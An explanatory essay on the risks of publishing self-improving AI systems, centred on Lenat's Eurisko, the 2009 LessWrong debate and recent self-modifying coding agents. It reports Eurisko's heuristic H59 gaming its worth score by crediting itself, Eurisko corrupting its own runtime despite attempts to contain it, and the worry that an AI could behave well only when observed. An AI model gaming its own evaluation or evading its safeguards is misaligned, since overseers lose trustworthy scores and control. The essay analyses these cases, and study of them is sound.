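# Is it dangerous to publish or reimplement self-improving AI architectures?

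## What self-improving architectures are and what it means to release one

A self-improving architecture is a program design in which the system changes the rules, code or training that determine its later performance. Whether publishing one is safe came into dispute in 2009 on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI. The post *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) proposed an open-source rebuild of Eurisko, an early-1980s program that applied rules of thumb to its own rules of thumb. Eurisko's author, Douglas Lenat, had never released its source code. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, replied that he was glad the code was unpublished and that a rebuild would not benefit humanity, because this approach led to AGI and not to Friendly AI.

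AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do. One commenter in the thread explained "general" by noting that the same human can learn an instrument, do number theory and build an engine, which the AI programs of the day could not. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) defines Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's own term, as AI with benevolent motivations that stay reliably stable as the system improves itself. Stability is the hard part, because a system that rewrites itself many times must keep its goals intact through every rewrite.

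The 2009 exchange was about a nearly thirty-year-old program that almost nobody could run. Researchers have since built language-model agents that rewrite their own code, and several have put that code online for anyone to download.

### Good's argument and the terms that came out of it

The worry is older than Eurisko. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought that someone would more likely than not build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

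I. J. Good was wrong about when the first ultraintelligent machine would be built. He was also in favour of building it. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, and he called it the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Most of the later literature on AI risk is about that condition.

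Good's argument starts from a machine that is already better than people at designing machines, so it doesn't cover a much weaker program such as Eurisko. Using it to warn against publishing Eurisko requires the further premise that a weak self-improver, or something built on it, could reach that level. Good's argument also doesn't address how fast improvement would happen. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe two opposing pressures. Every improvement makes an AI better at finding more improvements, but the easiest ones come first, so later ones take more effort. They expected the first pressure to outweigh the second but conceded that the rate is hard to estimate.

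Recursive self-improvement is improvement that also raises a system's ability to make the next improvement. An intelligence explosion, or "FOOM" in LessWrong's shorthand, is recursive self-improvement fast enough to carry a system far beyond human ability in a short time. Many programs modify themselves without improving recursively. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The lowest level is self-modification alone, as in a computer virus that scrambles its own code to avoid detection but gains no skill. Weak recursive self-improvement tunes performance within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns. Strong recursive self-improvement improves the ability to improve, and according to the paper, no deployed system has convincingly reached it.

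### What the system changes

A system may change its stored heuristics, its scaffold, its weights, or the design and training of its successor. These changes differ a good deal in what they make possible.

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that guides a program's search. The program Eurisko could write new heuristics and change how often it used old ones. According to LessWrong's article on Eurisko, one heuristic it found inserted its own name as the creator of other, useful heuristics, so Eurisko used it more. The episode shows that a system scoring its own parts may promote a part that exploits the scoring. Current agents have something similar in their saved notes and skills. The survey *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) lists one system, A-MEM, in which each new memory can revise the summaries and links of older ones.

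The scaffold (some papers say "harness") is the ordinary code around a base model, which is the trained language model the agent runs on. It consists of prompts, tools, memory and a control loop. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that begins with one simple coding agent that has a tool for running shell commands and another for editing files. The agent reads the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark, proposes a feature that might help, and writes that feature into its own code. The system then tests the new version and keeps it in an archive if it still works and can still edit code. One rewrite let the agent view part of a file instead of always loading the whole file. The base model and the outer procedure that picks which archived agent to modify next stayed fixed throughout.

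*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model reads a passage, writes out implications of it, and then trains on what it has written. An outer loop rewards the model for writing training material that leads to better answers afterwards. Accuracy on questions about passages that the model could no longer see rose from 33.5% to 47.0%. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), instead of training on text it has written, the model writes a program that directly edits its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The edit is kept only if it passes a fixed external check whose problems the model never sees.

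A system could also design and train the model that replaces it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" only for an AI system that does this with full autonomy, and says "We are not there yet". Anthropic reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, but people still chose most of the problems and decided which results to trust.

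Why does it matter which of these a system changes? Partly because it affects how far the system can get. *SIA* (2026) observes that scaffold edits mostly tidy up parsing, retries and the handling of tools, and rarely produce reasoning that the base model could not have produced from some prompt or other. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, put this into symbols. Write the system as $S = (W, C)$, where $W$ stands for frozen weights and $C$ for a scaffold the system can rewrite. Suppose that no scaffold the model is able to construct can lift the quality of its work above some ceiling $V^*(W)$. If the work starts at quality $V(z_0)$ and round $t$ of revision adds an expected gain $\eta_t$, then

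$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \le V^*(W) - V(z_0),$$

so the gains have to shrink toward zero. Getting past the ceiling takes new weights or a new architecture. The algebra is easy, as they say themselves. The ceiling is an assumption, and they have no direct way to measure what a given model could reach with the best scaffold it could build for itself.

That leaves room for surprises below the ceiling. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compare the agent to a craftsman whose hands never change but who keeps rebuilding the workshop. Checking only whether the weights have changed since the last safety test would miss a good deal. They work at a company, OnCorps, and they propose an experiment to test this hypothesis but don't run it. Still, the practical advice seems right to me, and too obvious to need the experiment: a scaffold rewritten after one safety test is untested until the next.

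These categories also overlap. Zhang and colleagues say that their kind of agent could in principle rewrite its own training scripts and train a new base model, but they left this out because such training takes so much computation. *SIA* describes a system that updates scaffold and weights together. So someone with more money may be able to turn a published loop that only rewrites scaffolds into one that rewrites weights.

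### What can be released, and what the recipient still needs

"Releasing" a system can mean anything from mentioning an idea to handing over a trained model, and the 2009 thread *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* covered several of these possibilities. One participant held off discussing dangerous approaches until someone open to persuasion began to advocate one, for fear that others would use the discussion as an "instruction manual". Another had found a thesis by Ken Haase, who claimed to have improved on Eurisko, and asked whether it would be irresponsible to post the link, while noting that the thesis was not hard to find.

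Someone who has only the idea still has to do nearly all the work, including designing and programming the system, running the computation and, today, choosing a base model. They do have a direction to try, and if they also hear that it succeeded, they can have some confidence that it can work.

A paper supplies more, but how much more varies. The person who proposed rebuilding Eurisko in 2009 spent half an hour with Lenat's most detailed papers and still couldn't say even roughly what the program's main loop looked like. He concluded that a rebuild would be "a big creative endeavor". Another commenter reported that Lenat's thesis was largely enough to reimplement AM, his earlier program for discovering mathematical concepts, for a school project. So the skill needed to reimplement a system from a paper depends on whether the paper describes the system's essential parts.

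Pseudocode, an outline of a program's steps in near-English, specifies the main loop. The recipient still has to turn it into software, which is much easier than it was in 2009. If one company's models can write four-fifths of its merged code, a competent programmer with access to such a model can probably turn an outline into a working program quickly.

Someone who has working code still needs computing power and a base model. Zhang and colleagues published the code of the Darwin Gödel Machine, but their agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, commercial models available through their makers' paid services. A company that sells access to a base model can, at least in principle, cut a user off. One run on the benchmark SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, which is too much for most hobbyists but a trivial expense for a company.

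An agent's published code, or scaffold, can become more capable after release because people can run it with newer models. Zhang and colleagues took the best agent from their run and switched its base model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model that the search had not used. The agent solved 59.5% of a set of 200 tasks, while the simple starting agent solved 19.0% with the same model. The benefit was much smaller with o3-mini, where the scores were 33.0% and 23.0%. Still, if a scaffold is safe to publish only because today's models are too weak to do much with it, it will stop being safe as models improve.

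Logs and prompts may be more useful to a recipient than the code. Zhang and colleagues promised to release the full record of their agents' self-modifications, and their paper describes the changes that led to the best agents. Someone with this information can copy the finished agent without repeating the two-week search that found it.

Releasing weights gives recipients the base model itself. They need hardware to run it, and more hardware and some skill to train it further, but they don't need anyone's permission. This matters a lot for systems like SEAL, because a method that updates weights is of little use to people who have no weights they can change. Zweiger and colleagues ran some of their experiments on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model whose weights are public. With access to a running system, users need only an account and some money, but the provider keeps the weights, can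 monitor how people use the system, and can shut it down.

### How a release could do harm

A released program might itself run out of control. In the extreme case, someone who downloaded the code would start Good's explosion. A self-improving program could also do harm without an explosion. Zhang and colleagues warn that a loop which selects only for benchmark scores could introduce vulnerabilities or unwanted behaviour, amplify them over generations, and produce code too tangled for people to oversee. They ran their agents under strict time limits in sandboxes, isolated environments from which the agents could not alter the host machine, and found no sign of harmful behaviour. They also planned to make sandboxing the default in the version they released. A publisher can do little more than set such a default, because anyone who has the source code can remove it.

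A release might instead do harm by speeding up the whole field. One commenter in the 2009 thread called the contest between AGI and Friendly AI research zero-sum, arguing that any progress toward AGI without matching progress toward Friendly AI is a step backwards, even if AGI is still a century off. On that view, publishing even a modest, well-behaved, sandboxed system can do harm merely because other people learn from it. It is very hard to say how much any one publication speeds up the field. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds that leading companies already use AI to speed up their own AI research, and that experts have no consensus on whether progress will accelerate or level off as they do more of it.

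Another danger is misuse, in which the program works as intended but the person running it intends harm. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger coding agent could help people write harmful code as readily as it helps them maintain software. Many ordinary tools carry the same risk, and neither Good's argument nor the idea of Friendly AI has much bearing on it.

Withholding code makes a runaway or misuse less likely, because fewer people can run the program. It does much less to prevent acceleration, since a capable research group may need only the idea and the news that it worked.

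## Eurisko: how it worked, the withheld code and what its recovery showed

Before 2023, almost everything outsiders knew about Eurisko came from its creator, Lenat. The fullest description is his *EURISKO* (1983), a 38-page article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* that explains the design at length but includes very little code. The article discusses the program's failures openly, but there is often no independent account of the successes.

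### AM, the program that came before

Eurisko grew out of AM, the Automated Mathematician, which Lenat wrote for his doctorate at Stanford in the mid-1970s. An earlier program of his had reproduced another researcher's work perfectly but could do nothing else, and he decided that a specific target makes success too easy, so he gave AM none. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that he gave AM 115 concepts from set theory, the mathematics of collections, along with a few hundred heuristics, and left it to explore.

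AM stored each concept as a record (a "unit", in Lenat's terms) with named fields ("slots"). One slot held the concept's definition, a short Lisp program that returned "true" for examples of the concept and "false" for everything else. For "set of sets", the program checked that a thing was a set and that all its members were sets. AM made new concepts by editing these programs. If a heuristic recommended generalising "set of sets", AM could replace "set" with "list" in the code, assume that the result defined something, create a unit for it and start looking for examples.

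This worked surprisingly well for a while. AM arrived at the natural numbers, then addition, multiplication and divisors. A heuristic for looking at extreme cases led it to numbers with only two divisors, the primes. But after about 200 discoveries, the share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, and it worked on such things as numbers that are both odd and even.

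Lenat explained that AM was searching through short Lisp programs, and that many useful mathematical ideas are short programs in Lisp because the language has close ties to mathematics. He wrote that this made AM's success look "much more like a fluke". As AM built on its own results, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and blind edits to code that long rarely produce anything sensible. Someone who had seen only the first 200 discoveries might have mistaken them for the start of an intelligence explosion.

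### How Eurisko worked

AM's heuristics dealt with sets and were of little help once the program moved on to number theory. The obvious remedy was to treat heuristics as another subject to explore, so that the method that had produced new mathematics would also produce new heuristics. Lenat started on this in 1976, and the results were repeatedly terrible. Each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, and many of these parts ran to more than a page of Lisp. Edits broke them for the same reason they had broken AM's longer definitions.

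Splitting the heuristics into smaller pieces eventually worked. Instead of one IF slot, a heuristic had a slot for a quick test of whether it might be relevant, another for a slower and stricter test, and others for conditions such as having enough time. The THEN part was also split, with separate slots for defining new concepts, making conjectures and printing messages. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. Edits to these small pieces, each with a known purpose, often produced usable heuristics.

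Everything in Eurisko is a unit, including the heuristics and the kinds of slot. Most units have a worth rating between 0 and 1000. When Lenat had Eurisko design fleets for a war game, the unit for a weapon called the energy gun started with a worth of 500. Its worth fell to 100 after simulated battles in which enough armour made a ship immune to the gun and ships that carried it kept losing. A separate rating, for how useful the unit had been as raw material for new ideas, fell from 500 to 400 after Eurisko spent some time looking for analogies with other weapons and found little.

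The program runs as three nested loops. It picks a topic, such as number theory or games, and works on it for minutes to days. Each topic has an agenda, a queue of tasks ranked by the reasons for doing them. Eurisko takes the top task, checks whether the reasons still hold, and moves it down the queue if they don't. Then it collects the heuristics attached to the task's concept and to more general concepts, tests which of them apply, and runs those until the time or memory set aside for the task runs out. A heuristic can fill in a slot, create a unit, change a worth rating or add further tasks. Afterwards Eurisko records the resources used and the results. A failed task usually goes back on the agenda, together with new tasks that might help it succeed next time.

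Since heuristics are units too, all of this applies to them. Lenat describes an unsuccessful change to one heuristic, H12. Eurisko had used H12 many times, and another heuristic was to try generalising any operator with a long record of success, so the task of finding generalisations of H12 went on an agenda. When the task came up, a heuristic that applied to it created a copy, H12′, in which the conditions of the quick relevance test were joined by OR instead of AND. H12′ passed its quick test much more often, but it passed the stricter test no more often than H12 had, so the extra activity achieved nothing.

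Eurisko deleted H12′ and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One ruled out replacing AND with OR in an IF slot of a heuristic, another ruled out generalising the quick relevance test, and another ruled out changing the main connective in any slot. Most of these were too sweeping, so Eurisko followed each only some of the time and recorded how well it worked. It permanently kept the rule about AND and OR and a variant of the rule about relevance tests. This counts as improving the ability to improve, but the gain is small because it only stops the program from wasting time on one kind of bad edit.

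Lenat stored Eurisko's control loops as units so that it could rewrite them, but he reports that this "has always resulted in bugs". Eurisko also had units describing about half of its own functions and 200 common functions of its programming language, Lisp. It found that EQ, a Lisp test for equality, was a faster and stricter version of another test, EQUAL, and swapped them in parts of its own code. Most of the swaps were useless or caused errors, but a few were improvements. In the same experiments, Eurisko found a way to overwrite some of Lisp's basic data objects, which wrecked the environment it was running in. Lenat found it hard to stop this from happening again.

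### The heuristic that credited itself

H59, one of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, got credit for other heuristics' finds by adding its name to every new conjecture with high worth. Its own worth soon reached 999, almost the maximum. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but couldn't see what was so good about it until they monitored it and found what it was doing.

Lenat could have added a check to fix the problem, but the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, so they would have had access to the check too. He ended up setting aside a small body of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify, which took away some of the program's freedom to change itself.

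Another heuristic recommended deleting every heuristic that the machine had written. Eurisko had written that one too and happened to delete it among the first, which solved the problem. Johnson mentions others that did little except trigger themselves repeatedly. None of these failures required anything like a motive. People noticed the problem with H59 because its rating was so high that they went to look at it.

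### What Lenat claimed for it

Eurisko's results in mathematics were modest. It started with about 200 concepts and ran for roughly 500 hours, considering another thousand, of which 200 proved interesting. Eleven of those were valuable new heuristics, about one for every two days of computing. None was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suspected that the field was too well explored, or that he had represented the mathematics too rigidly.

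He was happier with circuit design, where Eurisko searched for devices for three-dimensional chips. It would generate a device, work out what the device did to its inputs, check whether that matched any function it knew, and rate the result. Starting from doped silicon and electric fields, it quickly reinvented familiar components such as the MOSFET transistor. James Gibbons, the Stanford engineer who advised the project, thought this level too low, and the group moved up to paths of conduction. Heuristics about symmetry then led to a small device that computes both NAND and OR at once, which the group adopted as the building block of its designs. About one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting. Not every find was practical. According to Johnson, one memory cell would have been most efficient on the surface of a Möbius strip.

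Eurisko owes its fame to the Trillion Credit Squadron tournaments of Traveller, a science-fiction game. Players designed fleets on a budget of a trillion credits, following more than a hundred pages of rules about armour, engines, fuel and weapons. The tactics were trivial, so the better design usually won. Lenat entered 146 units to describe the game and supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, much like most entrants' fleets. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and looked for general rules that would have predicted the winner. If several rules fitted, it designed fleets that followed one rule and broke the others, then simulated battles between them.

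The changes were random at first, but patterns emerged that favoured more ships, smaller ships and thicker armour. The fleet that Lenat took to the tournament in July 1981 had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and armed with many small missiles. A typical opponent had about twenty ships, each with one enormous gun. In the usual battle, the enemy destroyed 50 of Eurisko's ships but lost nearly all of its own. In one simulation, a lifeboat was the last ship left on its side and nobody could hit it. Eurisko made a rule of including such a ship, and then designed another solely to destroy ships of that kind. Lenat won the tournament, and he told Johnson that he had never played the game before.

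The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and, by Lenat's account, published the final version only a week or so before the event, which would have been too late to search from scratch. But Eurisko had kept a general heuristic from the year before, that the right choice in almost any fleet design decision is nearly, but not quite, the extreme one. This quickly led to a ship with practically no defences, which filled a key role in the new fleet. The 1982 fleet was mostly very fast ships without armour, and it also won. Lenat said the organisers then asked him to stay away, because they would end the tournaments if he won again.

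If this is accurate, the 1982 result is the best evidence that Eurisko's learning was useful, because a heuristic from one search made a later, different search much shorter. The scope was narrow, though. Lenat himself says the program had found loopholes rather than principles of naval design. Under the rules, for example, damage to a crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first such hit left 100, which was still enough.

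### How much of it was Lenat

Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the victory and Eurisko 40%. After about every twelve hours of machine time, he reviewed the program's work, deleted heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. The fleet work had taken 1,300 hours of computing by the time he wrote his article, which implies about a hundred of these sessions. He maintained that the program came up with all the innovative designs, and that neither he nor Eurisko could have won alone.

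Both claims could be true even if the program's share was quite small. A person who chooses the survivors a hundred times supplies much of the direction, even if the machine generates every candidate. Lenat was also promoting his research, so one sceptic thought that even 40% was probably too high.

Others have doubted the tournament story itself. One anonymous critic found several of the anecdotes hard to reconcile with the printed rules. Lenat had written that some damaged ships in the 1982 fleet fired on themselves and sank so as not to slow the others down, but according to the critic, the rules allowed ships to fire only at the enemy. The unhittable little ship was supposed to guarantee at least a draw, but a fleet with no weapons left to fire counted as beaten. The rulebook already set out changes from year to year, so the organisers may not have changed the rules in response to Lenat.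 They also reportedly deny having threatened to end the tournament. The critic was recalling old forum discussions and couldn't link to them, so this isn't strong evidence either.

Critics also complain that the story changed over the years. In accounts from the 1980s, the winning ships were slow and armoured, but in a 2009 magazine interview Lenat described a vast number of small boats with powerful weapons and no defences, which just sat there. Some of this is probably confusion between two fleets, since his 1983 article describes the 1982 ships as unarmoured. But it also describes them as very fast and without large weapons, so the later version doesn't fit either fleet.

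It seems safe to accept that Lenat won. Traveller players have preserved a list of the 1981 fleet, and it matches the article well. It has 96 ships, 75 of which belong to a class named Eurisko with the low agility that he reports.

It may not have taken a program like Eurisko to find that fleet. Lenat thought that neither systematic nor random search had much chance, given some 50 parameters per ship and up to 100 different ships. He also mentions that the game's designers had used linear programming on a computer, which recommended about twenty behemoths, so having a computer wasn't enough. Still, an enormous space can be easy to search if small changes keep improving the result, and that seems to have been true here, since the search learned "more ships, more armour, smaller ships". Lenat himself reported the fact that I think most damages the case that Eurisko was needed, which is that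 the runner-up in 1981 had a similar though less extreme fleet, apparently without any help from Eurisko.

In 2013 a novice programmer proposed testing whether Eurisko was special by trying to match its win with publicly known techniques, such as machine learning and genetic programming, which breeds programs by mutation and selection. If these techniques were enough, the win would be better evidence about the game than about Eurisko, but if they failed, the program might be special. People replied with advice and a copy of the fleet list, but no replication came out of that discussion.

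### Critics and early rebuilds

Researchers had trouble working out what Lenat's programs did long before anyone argued about publishing Eurisko. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) objected to research built on large, impressive-looking programs whose theoretical content their makers don't always state clearly, because it gives later researchers no stable base. Their example was Lenat's AM, which performed impressively but used techniques that remained obscure.

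Paraprogramming Dispatches' *Some documents on AM and EURISKO*, a blog post that collects Lenat's papers, notes that he described AM only in rather informal pseudocode, which led to misunderstandings in the criticism that followed. Lenat answered his critics in another paper, but readers without the code had no good way to decide who was right.

People built their own versions anyway. A textbook by Steven Tanimoto describes Pythagoras, a basic clone of AM in Common Lisp, and a public repository whose name suggests a link to the University of Texas holds a version of AM in Prolog. The most serious effort was Cyrano, which Ken Haase wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1980s and presented as a reimplementation of Eurisko. Starting from operations on sets, it produced the concept of number and operations on numbers.

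Haase (1987) wrote in *Discovery Systems* that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines close, but no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed. His work on Cyrano suggested that one reason such programs stall is that they can't use the concepts they create as inputs to the process that created them. He later wrote his doctoral thesis, *Invention and exploration in discovery* (Haase, 1990), under the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

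Someone at a leading laboratory had already rebuilt Eurisko more than twenty years before LessWrong's members argued in 2009 about whether anyone should. That rebuild, Cyrano, may have differed from the original in ways that mattered.

### The code, withheld and found

In his thesis, Lenat told readers where on a Stanford computer they could find his first program, AM, and which files to load, adding, "So if you want to steal AM, take all four files!" White_Flame writes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that AM was available to people at Stanford, but Lenat kept Eurisko's source code private. When people asked him in later decades, he said that he hadn't kept a copy of either program.

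Lenat's reasons for withholding the code are not established. He may have had commercial reasons. He went on to build Cyc, a large database of common-sense knowledge originally meant to supply Eurisko with facts, and LessWrong's article on Eurisko speculates that he might have kept the code for that project, perhaps under commercial ownership. Sceptics have suspected that the code would have shown how much the program depended on him. He may also have lost interest in it. There is no evidence that he thought it dangerous, and even Yudkowsky doubted that danger was among Lenat's motives.

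Lenat died in August 2023. That November White_Flame, a Lisp programmer, was chatting online about how odd it was that Lenat had shared AM so freely but become so protective a few years later. "AM" is too common to be a useful search term, but Lenat's thesis named the program's files, and a search for those names led to SAILDART, Bruce Baumgart's archive of files from the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The archive held Lenat's directories, including AM, Eurisko and files related to Traveller. It had kept them behind a password during his lifetime, which explains why nobody had found them before. Lenat may well have been telling the truth when he said he had no copy, since the archive belonged to someone else.

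White_Flame put both AM and Eurisko online. *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, the repository for the older program, warns that one file is much newer than the rest and that running AM may require an earlier version. Eurisko was easier to run. Another programmer, seveno4, published a copy, *EURISKO*, that runs with almost no changes to the original in Medley Interlisp, a revival of the Lisp system of that period. Anyone can now download and compile it, start it with a single command and stop it with Ctrl-D.

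The recovery shows that Eurisko was a real program, which some people had begun to doubt, and that it still runs. It hasn't yet shown how good the program was. The instructions from seveno4 explain how to load and run it but give no results, and White_Flame's account doesn't describe what Eurisko discovers when left running overnight.

A rerun of the fleet design would be very interesting, though it wouldn't settle everything. The archived copy may not be the version that won, because Lenat did the Traveller runs on Xerox workstations and not on the laboratory's main computer. Someone would also have to make the choices that Lenat made each morning, or else leave them out. Leaving them out would be more informative. If Eurisko found a strong fleet with nobody pruning its heuristics, that would suggest the 60% of the credit Lenat claimed for himself was too high, whereas if it produced nonsense,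 his share was probably too low.

### How far the case reaches

Eurisko showed no runaway self-improvement on the machines of the early 1980s, and nobody has reported any since its revival. Slow hardware partly explains the 1980s result, but Lenat's article describes limits that a faster computer wouldn't remove. Someone had to type in the concepts of each new field, and Eurisko had no good way to test its ideas unless the field could be represented inside the machine. It needed a new kind of slot for about every seven heuristics it found, or its edits would have stopped making sense again. Its attempts to rewrite its own control loops failed every time. Lenat came to think that Eurisko lacked knowledge, and he spent the following decades on Cyc.

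The Eurisko case is decent evidence that Eurisko and close relatives such as Cyrano are safe to make available, which bears on whether the 2009 warning was excessive. It provides very little evidence about programs built in another way. A present-day coding agent, for example, starts with broad knowledge from its base model, and many of its edits to its own code work, so the things that held Eurisko back hinder it much less.

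## The argument that reimplementing such programs leads to general AI without friendliness

Yudkowsky tried to get Eurisko's source code ten years before he warned against rebuilding the program. In a mailing-list message, *Re: EURISKO?*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that he had emailed Lenat and got no response. Another subscriber believed that a friend had got a copy from Lenat and used it to build a bot for online chat channels, so Yudkowsky asked for the friend's address. In 1999 and 2000 he also wrote favourably of open-source "seed AI", meaning a program built to improve itself until it reaches general intelligence. At the time, he expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out for itself what was right. By 2009 he had given up that belief, which had been his main reason for thinking that such a project would end well.

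### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky's first comment in *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* was only two sentences long. Thom Blake, another member, took it to mean that nobody should work on AGI before working out Friendly AI. Yudkowsky answered "Not exactly, Thom" and gave a fuller argument, which comes to this:

1. A Friendly AI has to keep its goals intact while it changes itself, so it needs precise self-modification.
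2. Precise self-modification needs a precise theory of the intelligence that is doing the modifying, something like today's probability theory and decision theory but more powerful.
3. Eurisko's way of changing itself has no such theory behind it. It throws things together and keeps whatever works.
4. Followed far enough, that way leads to a program smart enough to FOOM.
5. A program that got there without a theory would not have good goals, and the result would be a catastrophe.
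6. Rebuilding Eurisko is a step along that path and not along the path to Friendly AI, so it does humanity no service.

He left the fifth step implicit, apart from a remark that the path ends in "shattered planets". He stated that Eurisko had not gone far enough to be dangerous and was only "a first step along that path".

The fourth step is easy to accept if "far enough" has no limit. One commenter pointed out that evolution produced people without a theory of intelligence. Whether a rebuild matters depends much more on the sixth step, which is weaker. A commenter objected that computing was also a first step along that path, and that Eurisko hardly deserved more blame than the computer. Nobody could undo Eurisko any more than the invention of computers, since Lenat had already built it and described it in print. So the argument needs the further claim that a working public copy would take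 people noticeably further than they had already gone. Yudkowsky didn't defend that claim in any detail.

A 2016 Econlib post answering a later version of Yudkowsky's case also disputed the fifth step. It argued that "not automatically nice" is a flimsy reason to worry, because no creature or group is automatically nice, including humanity. It proposed a weaker premise, that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice, which it called plausible only because governments would build such AIs on purpose. The correction seems fair but isn't very reassuring, because a non-trivial chance of danger justifies a good deal of caution if everyone could die.

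### What "precise" means

The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a good example of precise self-modification. It is a program with two parts that take turns. One part works on whatever task the machine has. The other searches through formal proofs, starting from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its present code, its environment and the reward it is supposed to collect. The machine replaces its present code with new code $p'$ only when it has proved that

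$$U(\text{switch to } p' \text{ now}) > U(\text{keep the present code and go on searching}),$$

where $U$ is the expected reward from then on. The right-hand side includes every better rewrite the machine might find later, so the proof also establishes that waiting would not pay. The search part is itself code, and the machine may rewrite that too under the same rule.

Eurisko had no comparable standard and evaluated its edits by their results. The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name from Schmidhuber's design but drops the proof requirement and tests each new version on coding tasks instead. By Yudkowsky's criterion, it therefore belongs in the same category as Eurisko.

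A Gödel machine makes only the changes to itself that it can prove are improvements, and useful facts about real programs are very hard to prove. One commenter in the thread, who had found theoretical papers of this kind too vague to program from, listed the Gödel machine among several designs and asked when someone would produce toy implementations. The machine's proofs also depend on its axioms, so a Gödel machine with a reward for making paperclips would change itself into a provably better maker of paperclips. Precise self-modification may therefore be necessary for Friendly AI, but it is nowhere near sufficient, and Yudkowsky claimed only that it was necessary.

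A commenter called rwallace, who thought strong recursive self-improvement was a figment of the imagination, saw an endless regress in relying on careful testing instead of proof. The most important ability of version $N+1$ is creating version $N+2$, which can be tested only by creating $N+2$ and testing that, and so on. The reply was that abilities are correlated. Version $N$ can give its successor other programming problems that are hard for version $N$ to solve but easy for it to check, and a successor that does well on those is probably better at programming itself too.

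That reply works for ability but not for goals. As one commenter put it, an AI's good behaviour under observation might be insincere, or sincere but "fatally misguided", or the AI might have a flaw that distorts its goals only after several rounds of self-modification. Good behaviour in a test therefore doesn't prove that an AI will keep behaving well, in the way that passing a hard programming test proves that it can program. This difference supports the first premise better than anything in Yudkowsky's own comments.

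### Two further reasons for caution

Someone asked Yudkowsky whether he really thought AI was so easy that "ooh, cool" was very close to "oh, shit". He replied that it depended on how cool the program was. Because he didn't know the space of self-modifying programs very well, he thought anything even "marginally cooler" than everything before it had a noticeable chance of going badly wrong. He said people could keep producing slightly cooler programs without harm until one day they produced a disaster, and he didn't know how long that would take.

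It helps to write this down. Suppose that self-improvement runs away once a program passes some level of capability $T$, which nobody knows, and that the most capable program so far reached level $c$ without trouble. The risk from a new program at level $c + \delta$ is then

$$P(T \le c + \delta \mid T > c).$$

For someone who has no idea where $T$ lies, this is above zero however small the step $\delta$ is, but it is zero when $\delta$ is zero. A faithful copy of Eurisko would only repeat a level that Lenat had already tried, so this reason doesn't apply to the copy itself, unless the much faster computers of 2009 would have made it more capable. It does apply to whatever people would have built next once they had working code.

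The commenter who called the contest between AGI and Friendly AI zero-sum thought the distance to the threshold was beside the point, because unmatched progress toward AGI uses up time that safety research needs. How much this matters depends on how close the race is. Let $L$ be the number of years by which the theory of Friendly AI arrives ahead of AGI, negative if it comes too late, and let $g$ be the probability density of $L$. A publication that brings AGI forward by $a$ years and Friendly AI forward by $f$ years changes the chance that the theory arrives in time by roughly

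$$-(a - f)\, g(0).$$

Someone whose guesses about $L$ range evenly from 50 years late to 50 years early has $g(0) = 1/100$ per year. A net loss of one week then lowers the chance by about 1 in 5,200. A week is surely far too high an estimate for rebuilding a program from the early 1980s that Haase had already rebuilt once, but if it were realistic, the harm would be appalling for a hobby project. A rebuild might also do good, if it taught people more about safety than about capability. Nobody in the thread tried to estimate $a$ or $f$.

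### Doubts about a sudden takeoff

Both reasons are much weaker if AI improves gradually and in many places at once. One commenter said the state of the art made it hard for him to feel any alarm about a FOOM. He cited a 2005 paper from a leading machine learning conference, co-written by a founder of the field, in which the test was a simulated monkey in a five-by-five playroom with a light switch and a bell. He did not expect such a system to take over the world any time soon. Someone replied that great apes and humans have very similar brains but differ enormously in what they can achieve, and that a team might get a similar jump by combining existing methods in just the right way.

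The monkey argument looks weaker now that programs write much of the software at leading AI companies. But the field reached this point through many years of work and vast amounts of computing, not through the lucky combination the reply described.

The economist Robin Hanson had already raised this kind of doubt with Yudkowsky in their blog debate of late 2008, later published as a book. Hanson noted that people use some tools to improve others, and that these relations can form loops in which better tools of one kind lead to better tools of another. He imagined a company, UberTool, that claims to have found such a tight loop that it will outgrow the rest of the economy, and he doubted that investors should believe it. He also cited Douglas Engelbart's laboratory, which in the 1960s built computer tools partly so that its own members would become better at building tools. The laboratory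 produced the mouse and many other inventions, but it did not take over the world.

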